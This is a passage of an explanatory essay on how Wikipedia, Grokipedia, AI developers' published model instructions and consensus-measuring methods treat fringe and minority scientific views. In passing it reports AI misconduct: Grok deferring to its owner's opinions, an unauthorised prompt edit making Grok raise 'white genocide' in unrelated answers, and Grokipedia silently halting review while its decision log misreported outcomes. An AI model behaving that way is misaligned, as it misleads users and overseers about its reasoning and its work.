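By 2025 editors had given the leak theory a long article, reporting that most scientists favoured an animal origin. That is close to what the evidence supported. Although later research has not shown that the leak theory is true, editors had been more dogmatic in 2020, when they rejected it along with the bioweapon story before anyone had investigated it properly.

### How departures changed the articles

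The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson traced what two decades of such disputes did to Wikipedia, in an article for the *American Political Science Review* in 2023. He chose 63 Wikipedia articles on subjects that public debate had linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism, and read the opening section of each as it stood at the end of every year up to 2020. He then graded how editors treated the fringe view:

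1. They present it as normal, without criticism.
2. They present it as one side of a live dispute, in the form "some say this, others say that".
3. They stress the expertise of the critics but let supporters answer. Steinsson calls this grade "false balance".
4. They report that the scientific community rejects it, and still give its supporters some room.
5. They state as fact that it is wrong and give its supporters no room.

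Over time the articles moved clearly towards the fifth grade, and none moved the other way. The neutrality rule stayed in place, but editors came to interpret it differently.

To find out why, Steinsson read the archived arguments and sorted the editors into anti-fringe and pro-fringe camps. He also took a sample of contested votes on how to apply the rule and checked what had happened to the voters. Pro-fringe editors disappeared at a higher rate. Some kept fighting the majority until administrators banned them, and others gave up. Each departure made the next one more likely. The editors who stayed knew the procedures better and were numerous enough to undo a lone opponent's changes. They could also decide which sources counted. In 2017 they voted to stop using the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, for statements of fact, and over the next four years they did the same with 38 other sources.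 Steinsson argues that the editors who had blocked earlier attempts were no longer there to vote.

He considered other explanations for the change. It began well before the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election in 2016, so alarm about fake news cannot explain most of it. New editors probably didn't cause it either, because experienced editors usually win arguments with them. Editors of the Croatian Wikipedia had the same core rules but ended up supporting pseudohistory, so the outcome seems to depend at least as much on which editors stay to apply a rule as on the rule's wording.

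The Signpost's review (2023) raised several objections. Steinsson published his grading of the articles but not his sorting of the editors, so other researchers can't check the part of the study his explanation depends on. He counted support for conservatism as part of being pro-fringe, with little justification, which makes it hard to separate a shift towards science from a shift in politics. The reviewer also doubted that the result would hold for topics outside America's culture wars.

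The grades also measure how firmly editors reject a view, not whether they are right to reject it. The fifth grade is accurate for homeopathy. An article on the laboratory leak that had reached that grade in 2020 would have been wrong, yet Steinsson's method would have recorded the same kind of progress in both cases.

### Sanger's case

Larry Sanger, who founded Wikipedia with Wales, regards this history as a takeover. In his 2025 proposals for reform, Encyclosphere's *Nine Theses*, he calls the "consensus" by which editors settle disputes "an institutional fiction" that hides legitimate dissent. He would also let editors write competing articles on the same subject, abolish the lists of disfavoured sources, restore the original neutrality policy, let the public rate articles and end indefinite bans.

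Sanger's best argument comes from Steinsson's study, although Steinsson plainly prefers the later Wikipedia. Due weight depends on reliable sources, but the editors who won earlier disputes decide which sources are reliable. Even without bad faith, a winning camp can downgrade the sources its opponents rely on and then object that no reliable source supports their view. If a downgraded newspaper were the first to find good evidence of a laboratory accident in Wuhan, editors could not rely on its report until a better-regarded outlet had repeated it.

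The circle is weaker in science than in politics because Wikipedia's editors don't run the journals. If a large, well-conducted trial had found that homeopathy worked, a leading medical journal would have published it, reviewers would have discussed it, and editors could not have kept it out, but no such trial appeared. The editors' firm line has held up well in four of the five disputes, with some reservations about acupuncture. So Sanger's argument is strongest where the first reliable evidence is likely to come from reporters or governments rather than laboratories.

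His remedies have problems of their own. Someone who looks up homeopathy because they can't judge it would have to choose between two articles, one of them by homeopaths. Public ratings would help only if readers could tell which article was right. OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up clicks suggests that readers would often rate the article they found agreeable higher.

Wikipedia's editors banned Sanger on 22 June 2026. According to The Signpost, they accused him of canvassing his 90,000 followers on X to support a project for "intellectual diversity" on Wikipedia, and many feared that he was encouraging people to expose editors' identities. Proposals to restrict him to work on articles won support but no consensus. The ban was for conduct, like Abd's and Ullman's, but it also removed the majority's best-known critic from the discussion, which is the process Steinsson described.

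### Grokipedia as a rival

On 27 October 2025, Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its model Grok. Musk presented it as a corrective to Wikipedia's political bias. Readers can suggest changes, but the model decides whether to make them. In *Grokipedia*, Sanger calls it "the next step" after crowdsourcing. If Wikipedia's faults come from a self-selected group of editors, an encyclopedia without editors should avoid them.

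Much of Grokipedia's text came from Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected almost all of Grokipedia's 885,279 articles in its first days and found that 56 per cent carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, compared 17,790 pairs of articles and classed about a third as highly similar. In the other two thirds, Grokipedia's versions were longer and harder to read, and had 21 references per thousand words compared with Wikipedia's 35. Where the texts diverged, Grokipedia's news sources leaned further right on average than Wikipedia's but were still mostly left-leaning. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) found that Grok often kept an article's narrative structure while changing its content and framing.

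Grok also drew on sources that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted. Triedman and Mantzarlis found at least one in 5.5 per cent of Grokipedia's articles, compared with 0.6 per cent of Wikipedia's. Sanger could fairly object that Wikipedia's editors wrote the blacklist, but Triedman and Mantzarlis also used reliability scores that combine several outside ratings. By those scores, the lowest-quality sites had a tiny share of citations in both encyclopedias, but the share was three times as large in Grokipedia. These sites included Natural News, which campaigns against vaccines.

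The studies seem to disagree about academic sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 19 academic sites among the hundred that Grokipedia cited most, and only two among Wikipedia's hundred. In *Epistemic Substitution*, Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2025) found the reverse. In a thousand heavily edited articles collected in September 2026, the academic share of citations was about 2.7 times higher in Wikipedia than in Grokipedia. Different counting methods probably explain part of the disagreement. Triedman and Mantzarlis classified websites, so a scholarly book on Google Books counted as Google Books. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified each cited work, and about a tenth of Wikipedia's citations are links to scanned books. The samples differ too, and Grok had rewritten many articles in the eleven months between them.

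The gap is narrower for science. In the 73 articles on science, medicine and technology, academic works made up 35 per cent of citations in the average Wikipedia article and 25 per cent in the average Grokipedia article. Companies' own publications made up 11 per cent in Wikipedia and 19 per cent in Grokipedia, and relying on a manufacturer is an obvious weakness in an article about its drug or battery. But Mehdizadeh and colleagues stress that they measured types of source, not accuracy. None of these comparisons tested whether Grokipedia does better on the cases that matter most to Sanger's argument, in which a minority was right and Wikipedia's editors had shut it out. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, the journalist Adair (2026) credits Grokipedia with finding obscure details that Wikipedia lacks.

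Grokipedia's handling of corrections has been a clearer failure. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, noticed that requests to mention SpaceX's IPO had been waiting for weeks. They examined more than 34,000 pages and found no decision on any suggestion after late April, with 13,002 suggestions still in the queue. The log of earlier decisions was also unreliable, because after a mass rewrite in March many changes that Grok had accepted appeared as rejected, even where the new text was still in the article. xAI gave no explanation. Grok began checking pages and handling suggestions again in September, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026).

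Grokipedia therefore prevents the editors who stay from gradually capturing an article, but it gives control to a single company instead. A homeopath who loses an argument on Wikipedia can see who won it and what they said, but on Grokipedia could have waited five months for an answer because nobody was running the queue. AI assistants also pass on Grokipedia's text. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 count of about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with roughly 25 million of Wikipedia.

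### From encyclopedia to assistant

The most useful habit an assistant's developers can borrow from Wikipedia's editors is dividing a topic into separate claims before grading any of them. Editors handled GM food well once they had narrowed the claim to the effects of current foods on human health. They handled the origin of COVID-19 badly while they graded the claim of a lab accident together with the claim of a bioweapon. When a user asks whether acupuncture is nonsense, the assistant should likewise assess whether qi exists separately from whether acupuncture helps back pain.

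Language models can also follow Wikipedia's principle of proportion, but they should judge it relative to the user's question instead of an article's subject. They can follow its principle of attribution unchanged. A reader learns who made the judgment, what they concluded and how sure they were from "The CIA leaned towards a research-related origin, with low confidence", but almost nothing from "some believe it came from a lab".

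Giving a model the rules may not make it apply them as editors do. In *Seeing Like an AI*, which The Signpost reviewed in July 2026, researchers gave language models Wikipedia's neutrality policy and asked them to identify biased edits. The models were right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some flagged bias too often and others too rarely. These were older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current ones would probably do better. Another result may hold up better with newer models. When the models rewrote biased passages, 70 per cent of paid raters from the general public found the rewrites more neutral than the editors' own versions, although the models had made many changes that the policy did not call for. An assistant trained on the public's sense of neutrality may therefore learn a different standard from the one experienced editors use.

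Public argument is much harder for an assistant to reproduce. When Ullman cited the 1994 review to support homeopathy, an opponent who had read it replied with the review's own reservations. An assistant's user usually has no such opponent, so if the user cites only a study's favourable result or only its reservations, the assistant has to look for the other itself.

Wikipedia also lets anyone read every past version of an article, which is how Steinsson could show that editors had hardened their wording on homeopathy. When a developer changes a model, there is no comparable public record, because users' conversations with it are private. Outsiders can ask each new version the same questions and save the answers, as the *New York Times* did with Grok, but they have to start before the change. Published logs would also help if they were more accurate than Grokipedia's.

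Finally, thousands of people edit Wikipedia, and they can overrule one another. Connolley lost his administrator powers in the cold fusion case because other volunteers found that he had misused them. A user who thinks an assistant treats a minority view unfairly can complain to the company or switch to a competitor. Switching could have the same effect that departures had on Wikipedia. If people who distrust mainstream science leave one assistant for another, each company will learn mostly from the ratings of users who already like its answers.

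## What developers and governments tell models to do

Users' ratings are only one influence on an assistant. Several developers publish the instructions they use to train or prompt their models, and the US government sets conditions for the models its agencies buy. OpenAI first published its Model Spec, a long set of rules with sample answers, in May 2024 and has revised it at least six times since. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, and xAI publishes Grok's system prompts. These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models often fall short, and studies such as *SpecEval* (2025) measure by how much.

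Two disputes from the COVID-19 pandemic help show how the instructions differ. An assistant that simply repeated the World Health Organization (WHO) would have been wrong in the first and right in the second. In March 2020 WHO stated as fact that the virus was not airborne. Many researchers who study airborne particles disagreed, and 239 scientists supported an open letter on the subject that July. WHO acknowledged airborne spread in 2021. The second dispute concerned ivermectin, a drug against parasites. Its supporters cited early trials in which it seemed to prevent many deaths from COVID-19, while WHO advised doctors to use it only in clinical trials. In July 2021 the website hosting one of the most favourable studies withdrew it over signs of fabricated data, and large trials later found no benefit.

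### Acceptance and evidence

In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI tells its models to describe significant views fairly, give the best arguments for each, and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". This resembles Wikipedia's rule of due weight, but OpenAI doesn't mention Wikipedia and instead names "scientific objectivity" and "deliberative discourse" as influences, as it did in the February 2025 version.

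Due weight depends only on a view's prominence, whereas OpenAI also asks the model to consider the evidence. OpenAI's first draft, *Model Spec* (2024), referred only to the "level of support for each view", which could mean prominence or evidence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* (2024) that popular opinion seemed to determine both how much attention a view received and whether it counted as true. The later wording partly meets that objection, but OpenAI doesn't explain what a model should do when a view's acceptance doesn't match the evidence for it.

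Acceptance and evidence diverged in both pandemic disputes. By the spring of 2020 there was good evidence that the virus could spread through the air. After a choir rehearsal in Washington State that one singer attended with symptoms, investigators counted 53 confirmed or probable cases among the 61 people there. An assistant that went by acceptance would have given the airborne theory a sentence or two, much less than the evidence warranted. With ivermectin, though, an assistant that trusted the published trials would have given the drug's supporters too much room. A formula for combining acceptance and evidence would not have solved this, because the model also needed to know which data were unreliable.

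### Trust in official bodies

Anthropic relies less on rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company generally prefers to cultivate judgment, though it accepts that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder for a manipulative user to get around. One reason for this preference is that training a model on a narrow rule can change its behaviour more broadly. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the user, may learn that protecting itself matters more than helping. A rule to repeat WHO's position on every medical question could plausibly have a similar effect.

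Anthropic instead asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence and reasoning, even when this means disagreeing with an official scientific or government body. Claude may also disagree with experts when it has good reason to. Under this guidance, Claude could have told a user in April 2020 that WHO was too confident in ruling out airborne spread of COVID-19. It could also have recommended ivermectin a year later if it had misjudged the trials.

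An official body's position can differ from the scientific consensus. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to state that "vaccines do not cause autism" was not an evidence-based claim. Researchers in the field still held that vaccines do not cause autism, based on evidence such as a Danish study of more than 650,000 children that found no link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. An assistant would have had to change its answer if it deferred to the agency rather than to those researchers.

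xAI's instructions go further than Anthropic's. The company began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after an employee's unauthorised edit had made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The published prompt told Grok to be extremely sceptical, in addition to the warning against blind deference to mainstream authority or media. In July xAI added that Grok should assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and should not avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

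Most of this is sensible if taken literally, because nobody should defer blindly. But xAI singled out mainstream sources for distrust without an equally specific warning about their rivals. The websites promoting ivermectin in 2021, which were not mainstream, deserved more suspicion than the WHO. Anthropic's wording is safer because it directs the model to evidence and reasoning rather than towards or away from a particular group.

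### Plain answers and balanced ones

OpenAI tells its models to answer plainly, "without resorting to false neutrality or excessive qualifications", when a question involves no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective. One of its examples is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. It also gives the shape of the Earth as an example of a factual question, on which the model should emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. These cases are easy, but for ivermectin the model would first have to decide whether the supporters' perspective was "valid", and OpenAI offers no test for that.

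In its guidance on even-handedness, Anthropic tells Claude to hold back its own opinion mainly when reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. When the evidence is clear, Claude should say so, even if some users won't like the answer. Anthropic states that even-handedness does not justify false balance.

Some topics mix both kinds of question. In *Intellectual freedom by design*, OpenAI promises objectivity, especially on politically contested topics, where it wants to help users explore several perspectives rather than offer a single answer. That is a good policy for whether a country should tax carbon. Whether human emissions are warming the planet is also politically contested, but the policy would produce false balance there. An assistant can avoid this by separating the claims, as Wikipedia's editors did with GM food.

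The companies also have to tell a model how confidently to answer. In 2024 OpenAI ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking discourages both needless hedging and false certainty, but it doesn't specify when a model should hedge.

Suppose a confident right answer scores 2, a hedged right answer 1, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −2. If *p* is the chance that the model's answer is right, a confident answer scores 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average and a hedged one scores *p* − (1 − *p*), so the confident answer does better whenever *p* is above 50 per cent. If a confident wrong answer scores −6 instead, the confident answer does better only when *p* is above about 83 per cent. Both sets of invented scores fit OpenAI's ranking, yet a model that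 was 60 per cent sure would sound certain under the first and tentative under the second. OpenAI also says that models should adjust their hedging when a wrong answer could cause serious harm, which is a reason to make the penalty larger in medicine.

### Correcting without persuading

OpenAI's first draft had a section headed "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In its example, a user asserts that the Earth is flat, and the model should reply that scientists agree the Earth is roughly a sphere. If the user insists, the model should say that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that it isn't there to persuade the user. OpenAI's example of a wrong answer apologised, refused to endorse the claim and called it a misconception.

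Mowshowitz objected that if information changes someone's mind, "that is a feature". The example also stops too early, because the user learns that scientists disagree with them but not why. The user might well have wanted to know how sailors, pilots or astronomers can tell.

By February 2025, OpenAI had changed how it wanted models to respond to people who ask for an argument. If a user writes that taxes are bad and invites the model to change their mind, the model should make the case for taxes. OpenAI now treats it as a violation if the model replies that the user is entitled to an opinion and that it isn't there to convince them. OpenAI had previously recommended almost the same reply to a user who believed the Earth is flat.

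Between the April and October 2025 versions of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI added a sentence on unrequested persuasion. It allows a model to explain that a theory or practice has no supporting factual evidence, but not to offer "blanket condemnation" or try to persuade the user. This suits a curious question about astrology but is harder to apply to homeopathy. Supporters of homeopathy can cite favourable studies, as Ullman did on Wikipedia, so it is not literally true that the practice has no supporting factual evidence, even though the evidence as a whole does not support it.

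Or suppose a parent asks which homeopathic remedy will protect a child from malaria on a trip to Ghana. A good answer must say that none will, that malaria can kill a child within days, and that a doctor can prescribe drugs that work. Anyone giving that answer would hope to change what the parent does. In its 2024 draft, OpenAI already accepted similar influence for a user who asked whether taking fentanyl twice a week was bad. The recommended answer described the danger of overdose and suggested treatment, and OpenAI acknowledged that information alone may influence people.

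A useful rule therefore restricts how an assistant influences people. The assistant can give the facts and its reasons, including unwelcome ones, and answer the parent's objections. It should not exaggerate the risk, leave out an inconvenient study or keep returning to the subject after the parent has understood. OpenAI's rule against steering the user already covers manipulation and selective omission. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 version of the Model Spec also clarifies how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises", such as the one in the parent's question.

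### Who can change the instructions

A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can override many of these defaults. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company instructs the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the assistant does so without presenting the other side. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A seller of homeopathic remedies could try something similar with its shopping chatbot, although OpenAI's separate usage policies forbid some forms of deception. In ChatGPT, OpenAI tells the model not to let outside customisation introduce biases or omissions that would stop users forming an informed opinion. OpenAI also promises in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) not to use its own system messages in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity.

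A model's owner can affect its answers without writing any instruction. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. xAI explained that when someone asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and looked for what the company or Musk had said. xAI then told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

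Governments also set conditions. China's 2023 rules require chatbots offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". In the United States, President Trump's July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* covers language models that federal agencies buy. Its "truth-seeking" principle requires these models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A second principle requires them to be ideologically neutral.

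The first principle is a reasonable short description of calibration. But the order does not name anyone to decide what is true when an agency disagrees with a vendor or with the researchers in a field. The second principle makes this harder. The order treats "diversity, equity and inclusion" as ideological dogma and lists unconscious bias as part of it. Psychologists disagree about how well the usual tests for unconscious bias predict behaviour. A model should be able to describe that disagreement like any other, but a vendor that wants to keep a federal contract has a reason to make its model avoid the subject.

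In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must write both principles into their contracts and obtain from the vendor basic documents about the model and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. If a vendor doesn't fix a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge it the cost of removing the model. The guidance relies mostly on disclosure, which is less intrusive than an official list of correct answers, but it also leaves much to the judgment of the officials who read the complaints. The order doesn't apply to what vendors sell to other customers, but a vendor may find it cheaper to adjust one model for everyone than to maintain two.

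People who read different newspapers and distrust each other's sources may still use the same few assistants. If those assistants give them the same accurate answers, they could restore some of the shared facts that a divided press no longer provides. But having so few assistants also makes it easy for their owners, and the governments that regulate or pay those owners, to change the answers for everyone. Published instructions, such as the Model Spec, give outsiders some protection because they can compare versions, but they can't see from a prompt or specification what a company has changed in its training data.

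### Three policies

The instructions combine three policies. An assistant can defer to the experts, report the range of views in proportion, or judge the evidence itself.

Deference is the easiest policy to defend for someone who can't check the answer. Specialists know things that rarely appear in papers, such as which laboratories are careful and which methods tend to fail. They usually know about a dissenter's argument and have often already found the mistake in it. The policy is also predictable. An outsider can check whether an assistant has reported the consensus correctly, and a user can't talk the assistant out of it with a clever argument. Deference would have protected users from a result on ivermectin that looked convincing. Its drawback is that the assistant repeats the experts' mistakes, and it would have repeated their mistake about airborne spread while people were still deciding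 whether to meet indoors.

Reporting views in proportion makes those mistakes less damaging. In April 2020, a user would have learned that WHO had ruled out airborne spread and that some aerosol researchers disagreed. Opening a window has little downside, so even a small chance that the researchers were right would have justified it. The policy also leaves the decision with the user. OpenAI argues in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that progress depends on the free exchange of information and perspectives. But users may not know what to do with a minority view. An assistant following the same policy would have told them about ivermectin's supporters, and some would have taken the drug instead of getting vaccinated. Reporting views in proportion therefore works best when the assistant also explains why most experts reject the minority view.

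An assistant can notice that the experts are wrong before they do only if it judges the evidence itself. A capable model can read far more of the literature than any specialist, including papers from neighbouring fields. This would have helped in 2020, when infection-control doctors and aerosol physicists used different definitions of "airborne". The assistant can also set out its reasoning for the user to check. And the consensus is worth deferring to only because people judged the evidence to reach it.

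The main risk is that the model judges badly and repeats the error to everyone who asks. It can't visit a hospital to check that the patients in a trial existed, and it may not know which published data other researchers already distrust. Anthropic is concerned about the effect on public opinion even when the model is right. It asks Claude to be careful about nudging people towards its own views, because Claude talks to so many people that it could make opinion more uniform. Deferring to experts can have the same effect, but experts can argue with and correct one another, while copies of one model are likely to agree whether or not they are right.

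## Finding out what the experts agree on

An assistant needs information about what experts think before it can defer to them or report their views in proportion. Nobody keeps a register of scientific opinion, so people estimate it by surveying researchers, counting papers, convening panels to assess the evidence, or reading the statements of scientific societies. These methods can give quite different answers to the same question.

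### Surveys of experts

In a survey published in 2009, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman asked Earth scientists whether human activity was a significant factor in changing average global temperatures. Of the 3,146 who replied, 82 per cent said yes. The figure was 47 per cent among economic geologists, who study ores and fuels, and 97 per cent (75 of 77) among climatologists who published mainly on climate change.

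A journalist could quote any of these figures as what "scientists" think. The climatologists are the group best qualified to judge the question, but their figure is based on only 77 people. Even if those 77 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 91 to 99 per cent.

That margin is a problem for anyone applying a strict threshold. Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University, proposed one in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022). He would count a claim as settled for good if at least 95 per cent of the relevant experts would call it an established fact without hedging, and if those experts form a large, international and diverse community. The proposal specifies what a survey would have to measure, though philosophers can dispute whether such agreement guarantees truth.

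Vickers and colleagues tested a way to measure scientific agreement. In June 2023, coordinators at 30 institutions in 12 countries emailed 20,085 scientists, each coordinator writing only to colleagues at their own institution. The email asked scientists how far they agreed that science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19, with five options from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Answering took about ten seconds, and 6,807 scientists (34 per cent) did so, a good response rate for an unsolicited survey of busy people. The network can be used to survey the same institutions about new statements at any time.

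The method has weaknesses. The two thirds who didn't answer may think differently from those who did. The coordinators wrote to scientists of all kinds, so a virologist's answer counted the same as a geologist's unless someone separated them afterwards. And a scientist who disagreed might have doubted the claim about the virus itself or objected only to the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt".

Whether a claim passes the threshold can also depend on how undecided experts are counted. In a separate survey in 2024, Vickers's team asked astrobiologists whether at least basic extraterrestrial life probably exists somewhere in the universe. Of the 521 who replied, about 87 per cent agreed, 12 per cent were neutral and fewer than 2 per cent disagreed. The claim falls short of 95 per cent if everyone counts, but reaches about 98 per cent if the neutral answers are dropped. Dropping them would be a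 mistake here, because nobody has observed such life and a competent expert could well answer "I don't know".

### Counts of papers

Researchers can avoid the problem of low response rates by counting the positions scientists take in published papers. John Cook and colleagues did this in 2013 with 11,944 abstracts on global warming or global climate change from 1991 to 2011. Two volunteers rated each abstract on a seven-point scale, whose ends were for abstracts that explicitly endorsed or rejected human-caused warming and gave a figure for the human share. The two volunteers disagreed on a third of their initial ratings. They could then revise their ratings, and another person settled any remaining disagreements.

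The well-known result was 97 per cent, but the same ratings support several other percentages.

| What is counted in the 2013 ratings | Result |
|---|---|
| Abstracts that endorse human-caused warming, out of all abstracts | 32.6% |
| The same, out of abstracts that take a position or express uncertainty | 97.1% |
| The same, leaving out the 40 that express uncertainty | 98.0% |
| Abstracts that do not reject human-caused warming, out of all abstracts | 99.3% |
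| Abstracts that attribute more than half the warming to humans, out of those that say whether the human share is above or below half | 64 of 73 (88%) |

The lowest figure leaves out two thirds of the abstracts, most of which didn't address the cause of the warming, just as a paper on an earthquake seldom argues for plate tectonics. Critics sometimes quote that figure as if those abstracts were doubtful. Cook's team also asked authors to rate their own papers based on the full text. Only about 36 per cent of those papers took no position, a much smaller share than among the abstracts, and the share of the rest endorsing human-caused warming was again 97 per cent.

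Mark Lynas and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2021 for papers published from 2012 onwards. They drew 3,000 at random from 88,125, excluded those that were not about climate, and found 4 sceptical papers among the remaining 2,718. They reported a consensus above 99 per cent, but this isn't directly comparable with Cook's 97 per cent, because they counted every paper that didn't reject human-caused warming as part of the consensus. By that rule, Cook's data give 99.3 per cent. By Cook's rule, Lynas's data give about 99.5 per cent, so agreement probably rose by about two points.

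Paper counts have other weaknesses. A prolific author counts many times, and a view that editors tend to reject will look rarer than it is. Papers from twenty years ago may record opinions their authors have since abandoned.

### The exact claim

In May 2013 a post on Barack Obama's Twitter account cited the count by Cook's team and said that 97 per cent of scientists agreed climate change was "real, man-made and dangerous". The volunteers had rated papers, not scientists, and had not rated danger. Most of the endorsing abstracts only implied that humans were causing warming, for example by assuming that greenhouse gases cause warming. Climate scientists accept the stronger claim that humans caused most of the recent warming, but the evidence for that agreement comes mainly from formal assessments, not from this count.

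Experts often agree that an effect exists but disagree about its size. Climate scientists agree that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, estimated the eventual warming at 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Nicholas Lewis argued for about 2.2°C in a 2022 journal article, and James Hansen and colleagues argued for about 4.8°C in 2023. Both estimates are minority views, but Lewis and Hansen's group accept the same basic physics as the IPCC. The 97 per cent consensus that humans are warming the planet doesn't cover how much warming a doubling would cause, so an assistant can't use it to refute either estimate.

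The astrobiologists' agreement varied in a similar way, falling from 87 per cent for basic life to 67 per cent for complex life and 58 per cent for intelligent life. A user who asks whether scientists believe in aliens needs at least two of those figures.

### Formal assessments

A panel can assess the evidence itself as well as report what experts think. IPCC authors grade their findings on two scales. *Confidence* runs from very low to very high and reflects how much evidence there is, how good it is and how far it agrees. *Likelihood* is a probability, with "likely" meaning at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 and "virtually certain" at least 99. When the IPCC gives 2.5 to 4°C as a likely range with high confidence, it means that the true value has at least a two in three chance of lying in that range, and that the panel considers this judgment well supported. An assistant that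 shortens this to "scientists are highly confident it will be 3°C" omits the range and its probability, and wrongly applies the confidence to a single figure.

Assessments are slow, and authors may leave out what they cannot yet quantify. In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected 18 to 59 centimetres of sea-level rise by the end of the century. It stated that the range excluded rapid changes in how ice sheets flow, because the published research gave no good basis for an estimate. Many glaciologists were worried about those changes, so anyone who quoted the range without the exclusion understated the field's concern.

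In medicine, many panels use GRADE, a system that rates the certainty of evidence about an effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as bias, inconsistent results or small samples, and can raise it for a very large effect or one that grows with the dose. A low rating means the true effect may differ substantially from the estimate. It doesn't mean that experts disagree or think there is no effect.

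Ratings also depend on the system used. In a 2024 *BMJ* review of earlier pooled studies on ultra-processed food, Melissa Lane and colleagues applied two systems to the same results. Under one, which mainly considers the number of cases and the statistical strength of an association, the link with death from cardiovascular disease was "convincing". Under GRADE, the certainty was "very low". Either rating can be reported accurately, so an assistant should name the system and explain that the association is statistically strong but comes from studies that cannot easily show cause.

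### Statements by scientific societies

Scientific societies issue short, public statements that search engines often return first. Usually a committee writes the statement and a board approves it, without a vote by the members. The statement therefore shows what the society's leaders were willing to endorse. It is good evidence of members' opinion when many societies from different countries and fields agree, and weaker evidence when only one has taken a position.

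Which scientific society takes a position also matters. The American Association of Petroleum Geologists rejected human influence on recent warming until 2007, long after the national science academies had accepted it. Its members knew geology well, but few studied the atmosphere, and many worked for oil companies.

A society may also be giving advice rather than describing the evidence. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended that children at high risk of allergies avoid peanuts until the age of three. This was a precaution with little research behind it. The academy dropped the recommendation in 2008, and a trial published in 2015 found that giving peanuts to high-risk infants early prevented most peanut allergies. An assistant answering in 2001 could have reported the advice and said that little research supported it.

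### Extracting a consensus with a language model

A language model can read far more abstracts than Cook's volunteers could. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, tried this on superconductivity in the cuprates, copper-based ceramics discovered in 1986. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance when cold enough. In ordinary superconductors such as lead, vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs. The cuprates superconduct at temperatures that this mechanism seems unable to explain. Physicists agree that electrons in the cuprates pair but disagree about what binds them.

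The researchers collected 179,538 publications on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most cited tenth from each year, about 17,900. Software grouped the abstracts by topic, and physicists refined the groups into nine candidate mechanisms. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini then scored each paper's support for each mechanism from 0 (not relevant) to 5 (fully supportive), guided by about 25 examples that experts had labelled. Some examples concerned no mechanism, to teach the model to return zeros. Of the papers scored, 5,446 (about 30 per cent) scored above zero for at least one mechanism, close to the third of climate abstracts that took a position.

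Three mechanisms received most of the support: crystal vibrations, magnetic fluctuations in which the magnetic moments of neighbouring atoms point in opposite directions, and strong interactions among the electrons themselves. The balance varied with the material and over time. Vibrations dominated the early literature, lost support to several other mechanisms after the discovery of the cuprates, and gained support when physicists found superconductivity in magnesium diboride in the early 2000s. Because papers on cuprates outnumber those on any other material, a single total for all superconductors would mostly reflect the cuprates. Cheng and colleagues therefore analysed each family of materials separately.

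To check the method, they rescored 50 randomly chosen papers with reworded instructions, reworded abstracts, different amounts of randomness and five different OpenAI models. The ranking of the mechanisms mostly held, though changing the model made the most difference. These checks measure consistency, and several models from one company could all misread an abstract in the same way. It is more reassuring that many of the patterns matched what specialists already know. Comparing the scores with a survey of the physicists would be a stronger test.

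Another limitation is that the scoring scale runs from irrelevance to support, with no separate value for a paper that argues against a mechanism. An assistant using such scores could tell a user which explanations are popular but not which ones physicists think they have ruled out.

The researchers also tried giving more weight to influential papers and newer techniques. A paper's adjusted score was

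$$O_i^* = Z\,O_i\,C_i\,\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i} e^{-0.05\,(2026-t_j)}$$

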